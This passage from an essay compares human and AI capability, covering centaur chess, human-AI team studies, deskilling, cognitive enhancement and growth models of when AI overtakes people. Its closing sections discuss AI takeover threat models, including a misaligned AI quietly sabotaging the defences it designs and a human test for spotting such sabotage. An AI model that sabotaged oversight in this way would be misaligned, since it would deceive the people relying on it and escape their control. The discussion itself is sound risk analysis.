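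The last large tournament with good data began soon afterwards. After 18 of its 29 rounds, centaurs led programs playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws (*The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel, 2014). By the rating formula, this lead equals about 40 rating points, or ten months of progress by the best programs. That may overstate the centaurs' advantage, because they played White, which moves first, more often than the programs did. If the two sides were equally strong, the centaurs would win at least 24 of the 37 decisive games about one time in twenty.

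Nearly all of the advantage came from preparing the opening. Centaurs scored 65% with White but only about 44% with Black. They also made human mistakes. One player missed a winning attack because his programs judged it a draw, while his opponent saw another program find it.

By 2014, the best chess programs were roughly 400 rating points above the best human, who would have been expected to score only about 9% against them. So people could still slightly improve a program's results even after they had almost no chance of beating it. But the benefit didn't last. After AlphaZero, *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) concluded that the human should not interfere, though people might become useful again if several equally strong programs disagreed.

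Correspondence chess gives players days for each move, so it should be where people can help chess programs longest. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he used to beat opponents by finding ideas the programs couldn't. Strong tournaments now regularly end without a win. An early champion finished with 12 more wins than losses, while Edwards won his title with only two wins, one of them from a clerical error. In his most ambitious game, he spent 37 moves forcing his opponent to advance one pawn, a plan he believed was beyond the programs, but the game was drawn.

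The large number of draws doesn't prove that people add nothing. Chess may be a draw with perfect play, and if so, even a much better player couldn't beat an opponent who made no serious mistakes. A commenter on *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* proposed matching Edwards and his programs against an unmodified program run by a novice. Without such a test, we can't tell whether people have stopped improving the play in slow chess or whether better play can no longer win games.

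### People working with AI in other jobs

The most thorough comparison outside chess, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination usually beat both when people had been better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI had been better. Working together tended to worsen decisions, such as whether a picture was fake, but showed some signs of helping with the creation of text and other content.

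The same person can improve a weak AI's answers but worsen a strong one's. Suppose a checker corrects half of the AI's mistakes but also wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers.

| Errors by AI alone | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by AI and checker together | 23% | 14% | 9.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |

The checker is equally capable in every column but starts to do harm when the AI's error rate falls below about 9%. A more careful person, who wrongly changed only 0.5% of correct answers, would remain useful until the AI's error rate fell to about 1%. Good training and a better division of work can therefore keep people useful for longer. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis didn't test this, since they gave the AI's suggestion to a person who made the final decision. They were also published by mid-2023, before most research on modern language models.

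Early workplace studies found that people working with AI did much better than people working alone. In one experiment that Bilalić and colleagues describe, ChatGPT reduced the time professionals took on writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of the work by 18%. But less skilled people gained most, and another study found that people sometimes did worse with AI when a task was beyond its ability. This kind of AI raises ordinary performance more than it raises the best that humans can do.

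METR's 2025 trial tested people much closer to that frontier. Sixteen experienced software developers listed 246 tasks on large projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. AI made them 19% slower, though they thought it had helped. They had a lot of knowledge of their own code that the AI of early 2025 lacked, so the result may not have applied to less familiar work even then.

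METR repeated the trial with newer tools. The developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty range included a small slowdown. METR thinks the true speedup was larger. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work. Others ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. The measured effect went from a slowdown to a probable speedup in about a year, much faster than the developers themselves could have improved.

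Scientists also report large time savings from AI. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 45-hour week, that would let them do about 18% more work. These are self-reported estimates, and METR's first trial gives good reason to distrust them. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

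Several other accounts support this. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that as ideas and analysis become easy to produce, scientists will increasingly have to choose which ones to test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that experiments are still slow and expensive. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), all three teams complained that they couldn't evaluate results as fast as AI produced them. They logged 33 exchanges with AI but recorded what they did with the result in only six. Poor record-keeping may explain some of the other 27, and the teams were working under time pressure.

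Getting better at testing and judging ideas therefore becomes more valuable for humans, but they also have a strong reason to hand this work to AI as soon as AI can do it well enough.

### Skills that people stop practising

If AI does part of a job, people may lose the ability to do that part themselves. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations performed without AI, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

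A fall of about a fifth in three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, which may have left doctors more hurried or changed the mix of patients. The study also didn't test whether doctors recovered their skill after a period without AI. The result justifies a controlled trial, but it isn't strong evidence of how quickly doctors lose skill.

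Better evidence comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. They solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students who practised without AI, but did 17% worse in a later exam without it. A second group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. They did even better in practice and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI. The first group failed to learn a new skill, which is different from an expert losing an old one.

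The wider evidence on learning is thin. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. This fits what happened with Go players, who studied with AI but had to play their professional games without it. Most workers have no rule against using AI on the job, so they may gain less skill from it and lose more of what they have.

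Losing a skill doesn't necessarily reduce what people can accomplish. Few people need to do long division now that they have calculators. But someone who has to check an AI's work needs many of the same skills as someone who does the work unaided. In the earlier example, a checker who caught only a quarter of the AI's mistakes, instead of half, would start to do harm once the AI's error rate fell below about 17%, rather than 9%. Deskilling could therefore stop people from contributing usefully while the AI was still making many mistakes.

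### A rising frontier or a passing stage?

For a fixed task like chess, the period when humans can improve on AI's work seems to be temporary, and its length depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose the AI in the earlier table starts with a 40% error rate. If its errors halve every four years, the checker remains useful for about nine years, but if they halve every four months, the checker remains useful for only about nine months. In chess, centaurs (human-AI teams) remained useful for at least several years after programs overtook the best humans. In Go, AI went from first beating a professional to far surpassing every human in two years, so people had little time to develop a similar partnership.

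Most jobs are less like chess, because people can change what they do. Brynjolfsson notes that AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but a radiologist has 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. He and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. About 60% of workers had jobs that didn't exist in 1940. When a machine takes over one task, people can often use the machine to do something new, which raises the limit of what humans with tools can do.

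That study predates modern language models, and its findings about particular tasks are out of date. The argument about new tasks is stronger, but it holds only if people learn those tasks before AI does. Most of the new jobs of the twentieth century took people years to train for. If AI learned a new kind of work within months, people might never become useful at it, even if new kinds of work kept appearing.

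Human plus AI is therefore a human frontier as long as people contribute something that AI can't. After that, the team may keep improving, but only because the AI does. Most workplace studies don't show how close that point is. METR's trials and the survey of scientists compare people who use AI with people who don't, so they measure what AI adds to people. To measure what people still add to AI, researchers would also have to test the AI alone on the same work, as the freestyle tournaments did, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of AI.

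## Could enhancing human minds close the gap in time?

People could also try to keep up with AI by changing their brains instead of their tools. Cognitive enhancement means using biology or technology to raise mental ability. Genetics would probably bring the largest gains, but only to people not yet born. Methods that work on adults could matter sooner, though their effects have been small so far.

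### Choosing among embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, they can take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. A computer then adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as IQ. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score.

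In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much this could raise IQ if the score captured the effects of all the common variants. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples and assumed that IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half that of the general population. The first row below shows their results. The second applies the same method to the accuracy that the screening company Herasight reported for its score in 2026.

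| Embryos to choose from | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ points gained with ideal prediction | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |
| IQ points gained with Herasight's reported accuracy | 2.7 | 7.3 | 12.0 | 15.5 |

The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ is s × e(n), where s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the embryos and e(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws usually lies above the average. e(n) rises slowly, from 1.54 for ten embryos to 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, because each additional embryo is less likely to beat all the earlier ones and would probably win by less. The chance is one in ten for the tenth embryo and one in a thousand for the thousandth. More accurate prediction increases s, which raises the gain in proportion.

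Polygenic scores have improved a great deal. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculated that using the best score of 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points. He put the ceiling for common variants at 9 points, somewhat below Shulman and Bostrom's figure. In *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), Herasight's researchers tested their score on thousands of pairs of siblings. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that sibling tests matter because a score can seem accurate by picking out families whose children do well for social reasons, which doesn't help parents choose between their own embryos.

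Herasight found that the score was about 88% as predictive between siblings as between unrelated people. After correcting for the unreliability of short tests, it estimated the score's within-family association with general ability at about 0.45. Scores vary about 0.71 times as much among siblings as in the whole population, so s is 0.45 × 0.71 × 15, or 4.8 IQ points.

Outsiders can't check the accuracy of Herasight's score because the company keeps its method secret. Another sibling study, *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, found that about half of the predictive power of such scores came from differences between families. If Herasight's score lost half its predictive power within families, choosing from ten embryos would gain about 4 points instead of 7. The sceptical *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic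 embryo selection* estimates a gain of at most about 6 points, which is less than the 8 points by which one person's results typically differ between two tests. Parents might therefore never notice the benefit, although it would show up in the average of a large group. The company and its critics disagree more about whether a gain of this size is worth selling than about how big it is.

Couples usually gain less than the table suggests. They typically have about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When Gwern modelled two groups of IVF patients, the 3-point gain from the 2016 score fell to 0.4–0.7 points. The same proportional loss would reduce Herasight's 7.3 points to 1–1.7. Couples with more embryos can do better, and *How to Make Superbabies* puts the gain from one company's service at 3–7 points.

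Some parents pay up to $50,000 for services that include IQ screening, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by UC Davis. In *Want a tall, smart child?*, Polyakov (2026) argues that the tests can't deliver what the companies promise and carry risks. There is also no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before companies may sell it (Live Science, 2026).

Embryo selection would do little to raise the highest level of human ability, even if it worked as advertised. If 3% of children each gained 7 IQ points and were otherwise typical of the population, the number of people in their generation with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 10%, but the most capable of them would be hardly more capable than the most capable people today.

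### Repeated selection and editing

Repeating the selection over several generations would produce much larger gains. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* traces the current form of the idea to Shulman in 2009. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again. Only the final embryos would become children. Each round might take six months or less, so ten rounds could take about five years.

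Shulman and Bostrom estimated that selecting the best one in ten embryos for five rounds could add up to 65 IQ points, and ten rounds up to 130. Selecting the best of a hundred embryos once would add only 19. Repetition helps because each round recombines the genes of the best embryos and creates new variation around a higher average.

Nobody has shown that repeated embryo selection works in people. Scientists have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but doing the same with human cells has proved harder. In 2025, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon reported making 82 human eggs from skin cells. About 9% of them developed for six days after fertilisation, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Repeated selection would require a similar process to work reliably many times in a row.

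In his 2024 survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement, says the main bottleneck is giving lab-grown cells the right epigenetic state, the pattern of chemical marks that controls which genes are active. Embryos need this pattern, which natural eggs and sperm acquire as they develop, but researchers don't fully understand how to reproduce it in the lab. Gwern thinks the whole procedure is more than ten years away and may not be feasible for decades.

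It is also unclear whether the predictions would remain accurate at such extremes. Benson-Tilsen calculates that with a score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ between people, raising an embryo's score by ten standard deviations would add about 50 IQ points. With Herasight's reported accuracy, the figure would be about 67. But researchers fitted these scores to people with ordinary combinations of variants, and nobody has a score extreme enough to test the predictions. Variants that are harmless in small numbers might cause problems together.

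Germline editing would instead change an embryo's DNA directly, with a tool such as CRISPR, so that every cell in the child's body carried the change. Gwern's *Embryo editing* discusses 2015 data in which the variant with the largest effect was worth about half an IQ point. Gaining 15 points would take more than 30 edits of that size, and most variants have smaller effects.

Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. Many variants in a polygenic score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with others that do. They are useful for choosing an embryo, but changing them would achieve nothing. The first gene-edited children, born in China in 2018, had edits aimed at a single gene. Scientists have not yet shown that they can find dozens of the right variants and change them all in a human embryo without damaging it.

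### Connecting brains to computers

Brain-computer interfaces could enhance the minds of today's adults, with no need to wait for a new generation to grow up. Current trials mostly aim to restore lost abilities. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), by Nicholas Card and colleagues, describes a man whose speech had become almost unintelligible because of ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement. Surgeons implanted 256 electrodes in his brain, and software turned his attempts to speak into words with about 97% accuracy. He could converse at about 32 words a minute, a fifth of the speed of ordinary conversation.

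The entrepreneur Elon Musk has larger ambitions. Erler and Müller say he fears that AI will make people obsolete unless they merge with it, but note that how this would work is much less clear. A common version of the idea is that people exchange information with computers too slowly, and that a faster connection would let them think at the same level as AI.

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that bandwidth into the brain isn't the main limit on thought. The retina can already send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. Reading delivers only a few tens of bits of text a second by ordinary estimates, far below the eye's capacity. People read slowly because they need time to understand the words. A faster connection wouldn't help without also improving the parts that make sense of the information, which make up most of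 the brain.

An implant could do some of the thinking itself, but then it would have to be an AI. Bostrom saw little reason to put such an AI inside someone's skull when it would work as well outside, with no surgery and easier upgrades. Each brain stores ideas differently, so one person's knowledge can't simply be copied into another's neurons. An interface would have to translate between brains, which might require human-level AI. Kitamura's limit on interfaces would apply even if engineers solved these problems, because it comes from the need for authentic consent.

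Some evidence suggests that implants can improve thinking directly. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded the brain activity that accompanied successful memories in epilepsy patients, then stimulated the same area with those patterns. The patients' performance on memory tests improved by about 35%. The study was small, involved people who often have poor memories, and didn't test reasoning. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's survey argues that interfaces have more potential than he allows, because human experiments have been very cautious and concentrated on the areas of the brain that matter least for intelligence.

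Benson-Tilsen is more interested in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, within one person or between two. Neurons might learn to use such links without anyone programming them. But he estimates that a major effect would probably take more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Their electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. No trial has made a healthy person better at difficult intellectual work, so there is no good basis for predicting when one might.

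### Drugs, stimulation and new brain cells

Drugs are the easiest form of enhancement to test, and their effects are small. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020), Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of many trials. Modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations on average, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21. These gains would be about two or three points on an IQ scale, but the trials tested skills such as memory and attention, not general intelligence. Amphetamine had no clear benefit.

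Results for brain stimulation are even less encouraging. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues reviewed studies of single sessions of weak electrical stimulation and found no reliable effect on healthy people's thinking. Other methods and repeated sessions may work better for particular skills, but there is no good evidence that stimulation makes people much more capable overall.

Better nutrition and less exposure to lead can help many more people. Where iodine deficiency is common, adding iodine to salt prevents serious harm to children's mental development for a few cents per person a year. That is an excellent reason to do it, but it wouldn't raise the maximum level of human intelligence much, a point Benson-Tilsen makes about removing lead.

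More drastic changes to adult brains are speculative. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that editing the genes in an adult's brain cells could add at most two or three standard deviations, or 30–45 IQ points. The edits would have to reach a vast number of cells, and many genes that affect intelligence act during childhood. He also considers transplanting more than 100 million neurons, though that would increase the brain's total by only about 0.1%. The commenter who was more hopeful about interfaces warns that badly connected neurons can be worse than missing ones.

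Another possibility is to scan a brain and simulate it in detail on a computer. The simulated person could think faster as computers improved and wouldn't need years to grow up. But neuroscientists understand little about the slower processes inside neurons. Benson-Tilsen also fears that a partial success would mainly help people build AI.

### Why some people want to try anyway

The main argument for enhancing human minds in response to AI is that making AI safe may be too hard for people as they are now. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky sees human intelligence amplification as perhaps the main way to avoid extinction, if people first delay advanced AI for some time. Much more intelligent people would then work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

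Benson-Tilsen agrees, and writes in his survey, "It is my conviction that this is the only way forward for humanity." He wants to create many people who are seven standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of about 205. Only about one person in 800 billion would reach that level by chance, so probably nobody ever has. Reaching it would take a gain of about 105 points over the average, but he expects a gain of only 50 from raising a score by ten standard deviations. At Herasight's reported accuracy, his goal would require raising the score by nearly 16 standard deviations.

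His argument that greater intelligence would help rests partly on a difference between making AI more powerful and making it safe. People who only want a more powerful AI can learn by trial and error, but those who want a safe one may not get a second attempt, because the first serious failure could kill everyone. They would have to understand the problem in advance, which depends more on good ideas and less on experiments. Extra intelligence should therefore help safety more than it helps capability.

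This is plausible if the danger arrives without useful warning. But if researchers can learn from weaker systems that fail in similar ways, experiments help safety too, and exceptional theoretical ability matters less. *New Paper* (2013), from MIRI, the research institute where Shulman had worked, leaves open whether repeated embryo selection would make safe AI more likely, since enhanced people might also build dangerous AI sooner.

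Benson-Tilsen also offers a reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. More intelligence would therefore probably help. He acknowledges that this isn't a proof. It compares whole societies at different levels of intelligence, whereas in practice a small number of enhanced people would join a race already under way.

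He also makes a more practical argument. Many people want advanced AI because it might cure diseases and create wealth. If enhanced scientists could do these things, there would be less reason to risk building it. But this only works if enhanced scientists exist before advanced AI does.

### A generation too late?

A child born from an embryo selected or edited in 2027 could begin research in the late 2040s at the earliest, and would more likely finish training in the 2050s. If repeated selection takes another ten years to develop, the first children born through it would start work in the late 2050s. Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2014, allowing time for research, for people to adopt the technology and for the children to grow up. He expected little effect on society before the middle of the century.

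The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. If that is right, the first of these children would start work about two decades too late. Even if the forecast is ten years too early, they would still be at school when such AI arrives. If machines instead outperform humans at every task in 2047, the old survey median, the children would have almost no time to work before then.

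The crossing formula shows how slowly AI would have to grow for enhanced people to arrive before it surpasses humans. The table assumes that they start work 22 years from now and that other people don't improve in the meantime. The last column shows how long raising human ability by 10% when they arrive would delay the crossing, if people are still ahead of AI.

| AI growth | Lead people would need today | Delay from a 10% rise in human ability |
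|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 3 times | 1.9 years |
| Doubles every 5 years | 21 times | 8 months |
| Doubles every year | 4 million times | 7 weeks |
| Doubles every four months | 70 billion billion times | 17 days |

In the last two rows, no plausible lead would be large enough. The same is true of hyperbolic growth unless the explosive phase is still decades away. Enhancement could make a real difference only if AI improved by no more than a few per cent a year, levelled off before it reached the best humans, or surpassed people at most research but remained poor at an essential part of it, such as judging which ideas to pursue. In that last case, better human judgement would still speed up research as a whole, as in Tadepalli's model.

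The other possibility is a deliberate halt. The commenter on Benson-Tilsen's survey left a similar line of research to work directly on AI alignment, because he thought there wasn't enough time for even one generation. Benson-Tilsen replies in the survey that there probably is, and adds that "delaying AGI only helps if you have an out". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad human-level ability. On this view, enhanced people would need a halt to have time to grow up, and without them the halt would have no purpose. But the halt would have to last more than twenty years, and governments would have to enforce it while the hardware and knowledge needed to break it became more widely available.

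*New cause area human intelligence amplification* argues that speeding up enhancement by ten years would still reduce the danger if AI were 40 or 50 years away. A reader makes the same objection about time in a discussion of it. The argument is correct, but the benefit depends on when AI arrives. For example, having enhanced researchers in 2060 instead of 2070 wouldn't help if dangerous AI arrived in 2040. It might also make little difference if AI arrived in 2100, since researchers enhanced in 2070 would already have had 30 years to prepare. The case for speeding up enhancement is strongest for people who think AI is likely to arrive between those dates.

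AI could speed up the biology, perhaps by working out how to grow healthy human eggs or find the genetic variants that affect intelligence. It couldn't shorten childhood, so genetic enhancement would still take about twenty years to produce a researcher. Methods that work on adults would avoid that wait, and a major discovery there could bring enhancement forward by decades. But an AI able to make that discovery might already be better at research than the people it was helping.

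## Does human progress delay AI or bring it forward, and does it make AI less dangerous?

The crossing formula assumes that AI improves at the same rate however capable people become. But people build AI, so more capable people may build it faster. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that raising human intelligence would probably speed up technology of every kind, including AI and the methods for controlling it. People might then face superintelligent AI sooner but be better prepared for it.

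### How much human progress speeds up AI

Suppose that human growth at rate h adds αh to AI's growth rate g, so that α (alpha) measures how much of human progress carries over to AI. AI then gains on people at a rate of g + αh − h. If people start K times as capable as AI, it catches up after:

t = ln K / (g + (α − 1)h)

Human progress delays the crossing only if α is below 1, and brings it forward if α is above 1. The table assumes that people start with a thousandfold lead and improve by 2% a year.

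| AI growth without human progress | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 230 years | 173 years | 138 years | 99 years |
| Doubles every year | 10.3 years | 10.1 years | 10.0 years | 9.7 years |
| Doubles every four months | 3.35 years | 3.34 years | 3.32 years | 3.29 years |

If AI grows slowly, the date it surpasses humans can change by more than a century depending on the value of α. If AI doubles every four months, changing α from 0 to 2 changes the date by about three weeks.

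No one has measured α directly, but the research yield r gives a rough guide. In the growth model that Ord discusses, if people do all the research, software efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as their research effort. If AI researchers improved as fast as everyone else, α would then equal r. Published central estimates of r range from 0.83 to 1.89, so α could be above or below 1.

Research also depends on computing power for experiments, which makes α smaller. In Greenblatt's formula, research output rises with labour to the power 0.55, so an r of 1.2 would give an α of 0.66. If AI did so much of the work that a 10% improvement in people raised total research labour by only 5%, α would fall to about 0.33. These figures are somewhat too low, because when a person finds a better method, the automated researchers also become more productive.

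In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that people still do limit research as a whole, so they may be more important than their share of all tasks suggests. If the last of those tasks is choosing which ideas to pursue, better human judgement could keep speeding up AI research until AI takes over that task too.

α also depends on where the most capable people work. A drug that helped only AI researchers would speed up AI while hardly changing what humanity as a whole can do, so α could be far above 1. If the same drug helped only doctors, α would be close to 0. So far, recruitment has probably mattered more than individual improvement, since no known form of enhancement could raise ability as fast as AI research staff have grown.

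Better computer chips are one kind of human progress that clearly brings AI forward. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his reasons for thinking that faster hardware is probably bad overall. It would give people less time to prepare, and let developers build powerful AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. It would also help small projects compete, and Bostrom expected those to be less careful.

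### Does gradual progress mean earlier AI?

AI that makes people more productive can also speed up AI development. Paul Christiano has argued that advanced AI will arrive earlier in a gradual takeoff than in a sudden one, if it is equally hard to build in both cases. In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems are useful before advanced AI arrives. They help with research, earn money that companies can spend on chips and staff, and take over other jobs, which frees more people to work on AI. In a sudden takeoff, AI isn't very useful until it passes some threshold, so researchers must reach that threshold largely without its help.

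For example, suppose advanced AI requires 100 units of research and people do 5 units a year. Without help from AI, they need 20 years. If increasingly useful AI raises their output by 10% a year, they need only about eleven and a half.

The argument is correct but close to trivial, because if the amount of research needed is fixed, faster progress along the way must mean an earlier finish. But nobody knows how much research is needed, and people's guesses affect what kind of takeoff they expect. Someone who thinks every improvement is hard to find may expect AI to progress gradually and arrive late, while someone who thinks only one idea is missing may expect a sudden takeoff next year. Evidence that takeoff will be gradual therefore doesn't by itself show that advanced AI is near.

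A gradual takeoff could still be safer even if it came earlier, because people would gain experience with weaker systems first.

### When an earlier date is safer

Suppose AI will surpass people in 20 years, but safety researchers need 25 years to learn how to control it. If some invention doubled the speed of everything, AI would surpass people in 10 years and the safety methods would be ready in 12.5. Bostrom called such an invention a "universal accelerator". Both dates would come sooner, but safety research would be no further along when AI surpassed people.

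If more capable people instead made safety research twice as fast and AI research only one and a half times as fast, AI would surpass people in 13.3 years, almost seven years earlier than without the speedup. The safety methods would still be ready in time, after 12.5 years.

Bostrom tentatively concluded that enhancement would help in this way. Like Benson-Tilsen, he thought safety depends more on insight and less on trial and error than AI development does. He added that it takes foresight even to recognise that controlling AI is an important problem. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's arguments, contrasts this with the worry that enhancement is itself a path to superintelligence and so could create the danger it was meant to reduce.

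Whether faster progress is safer also depends on the kind of risk. A state risk grows with the time people spend in a situation. *State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum, gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a transition, and its size doesn't depend mainly on how long the transition takes. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

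Bostrom thought that creating superintelligence might be a step risk, meaning a one-time risk from the transition itself, especially if takeoff was fast. Good preparation would then matter more than speed. He judged the present world's state risks, which accumulate over time, to be low enough that waiting another decade would add little danger, while a decade of preparation could make the transition much safer. The balance could change if engineered diseases or wars between major powers became more likely.

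*Superintelligence 27* reports Kenzi Amodei's objection that the state risks may be larger than they look. There are about 10²² stars within view but no sign that any civilisation has spread among them, so something must nearly always prevent this. A hostile AI that took over its planet and expanded into space would be visible too, so it can't be the usual explanation. Civilisations may instead tend to destroy themselves in some other way before they build such an AI. This is weak evidence, because the obstacle could just as well be one that humans have already passed, such as the origin of life.

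### Speeding up defences

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. This could reduce the danger from AI without changing the crossing date. For example, better ventilation would make a biological attack less deadly without affecting how capable AI is. Institutions also matter, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space among the questions people should prepare for.

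It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, but might also help companies or governments control their users. Even a vaccine could help an attacker who gave it only to their own side. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence itself among the technologies to speed up, because it could help people defend themselves against dangerous nanotechnology. Some alignment research can also make AI more capable.

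Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes a version of the idea called defensive acceleration, which means building technologies that favour defence without giving more power to central authorities. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) worries that whoever controls a centralised defence could also become a danger.

*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applied this to the scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet the scenario allows for cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, so people should have much better protection against disease by then.

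By Buterin's rough estimate, cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, rapid testing and isolation threefold, and stronger immune defences one and a half times, for a combined 18-fold reduction. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. The combined measures would bring that number below one, and the outbreak would die out. But if a biological weapon as contagious as measles spread undetected by the tests, only a sixfold reduction would remain. Each case would then infect about 2.5 others, and the disease would keep spreading. The defence therefore depends heavily on detecting unfamiliar viruses, and Buterin also wants to improve that detection.

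Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If software developers have AI that finds flaws as well as an attacker's AI does, they can fix those flaws before releasing a program. If a superintelligent AI tries to manipulate people, each person could use their own slightly weaker AI to check what it tells them. He thinks such defences could make an attack likely enough to fail that a powerful AI wouldn't risk it, though he doesn't expect them to guarantee victory.

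### Could those defences fail?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, points out that these defences depend on AI that is loyal to its users, which nobody in the scenario learns to build in time. The most capable AI systems would design most of the defences. If those systems wanted to take over, they could neglect whatever would stop them while making impressive progress on everything else. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski argues that a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any people had thought of.

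Tom Davidson is more hopeful that people could notice sabotage. They could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts make a separate list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what such an omission meant. The test also works only for ideas that human experts can find and judge, so human skill in security and biology would still matter after AI became better at both.

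Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how far behind the defenders could be without losing. Kokotajlo fears that friendly AI systems would lose if they were six months behind hostile ones. Davidson thinks such a gap might not be decisive, because large physical projects take years.

How much a six-month lead matters depends on how AI capability grows. If capability doubles every year, a project six months ahead is always 1.4 times as capable as its rival. In the hyperbolic example near the start, where capability reaches infinity in year 6, the leader is 1.5 times as capable in year 5, six times at year 5.9 and 51 times at year 5.99. If the outcome of a conflict depends on that ratio, defenders six months behind have a reasonable chance while AI capability grows steadily, but very little chance near the end of an explosion.

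People also have to build the defences before they need them. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asks why nobody had already built AI that could talk people out of delusions encouraged by other AI. Protective technology may not exist when the danger arrives, though his example doesn't show that defence is impossible. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that defences would have a better chance if advanced AI took longer to arrive.

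### Gaining time by slowing AI

Slowing AI directly would delay the point at which it surpasses people far more than making people more capable would. If AI starts a thousandfold behind people and doubles every year, halving its growth rate moves that point from year 10 to year 20. For the same delay, people would have to become 41% more capable every year, even if none of that progress sped up AI. If α were 0.5, their ability would have to double every year.

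In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), both countries would be able to verify the slowdown, and companies would be open about everything except their models' weights. AI would still transform society, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

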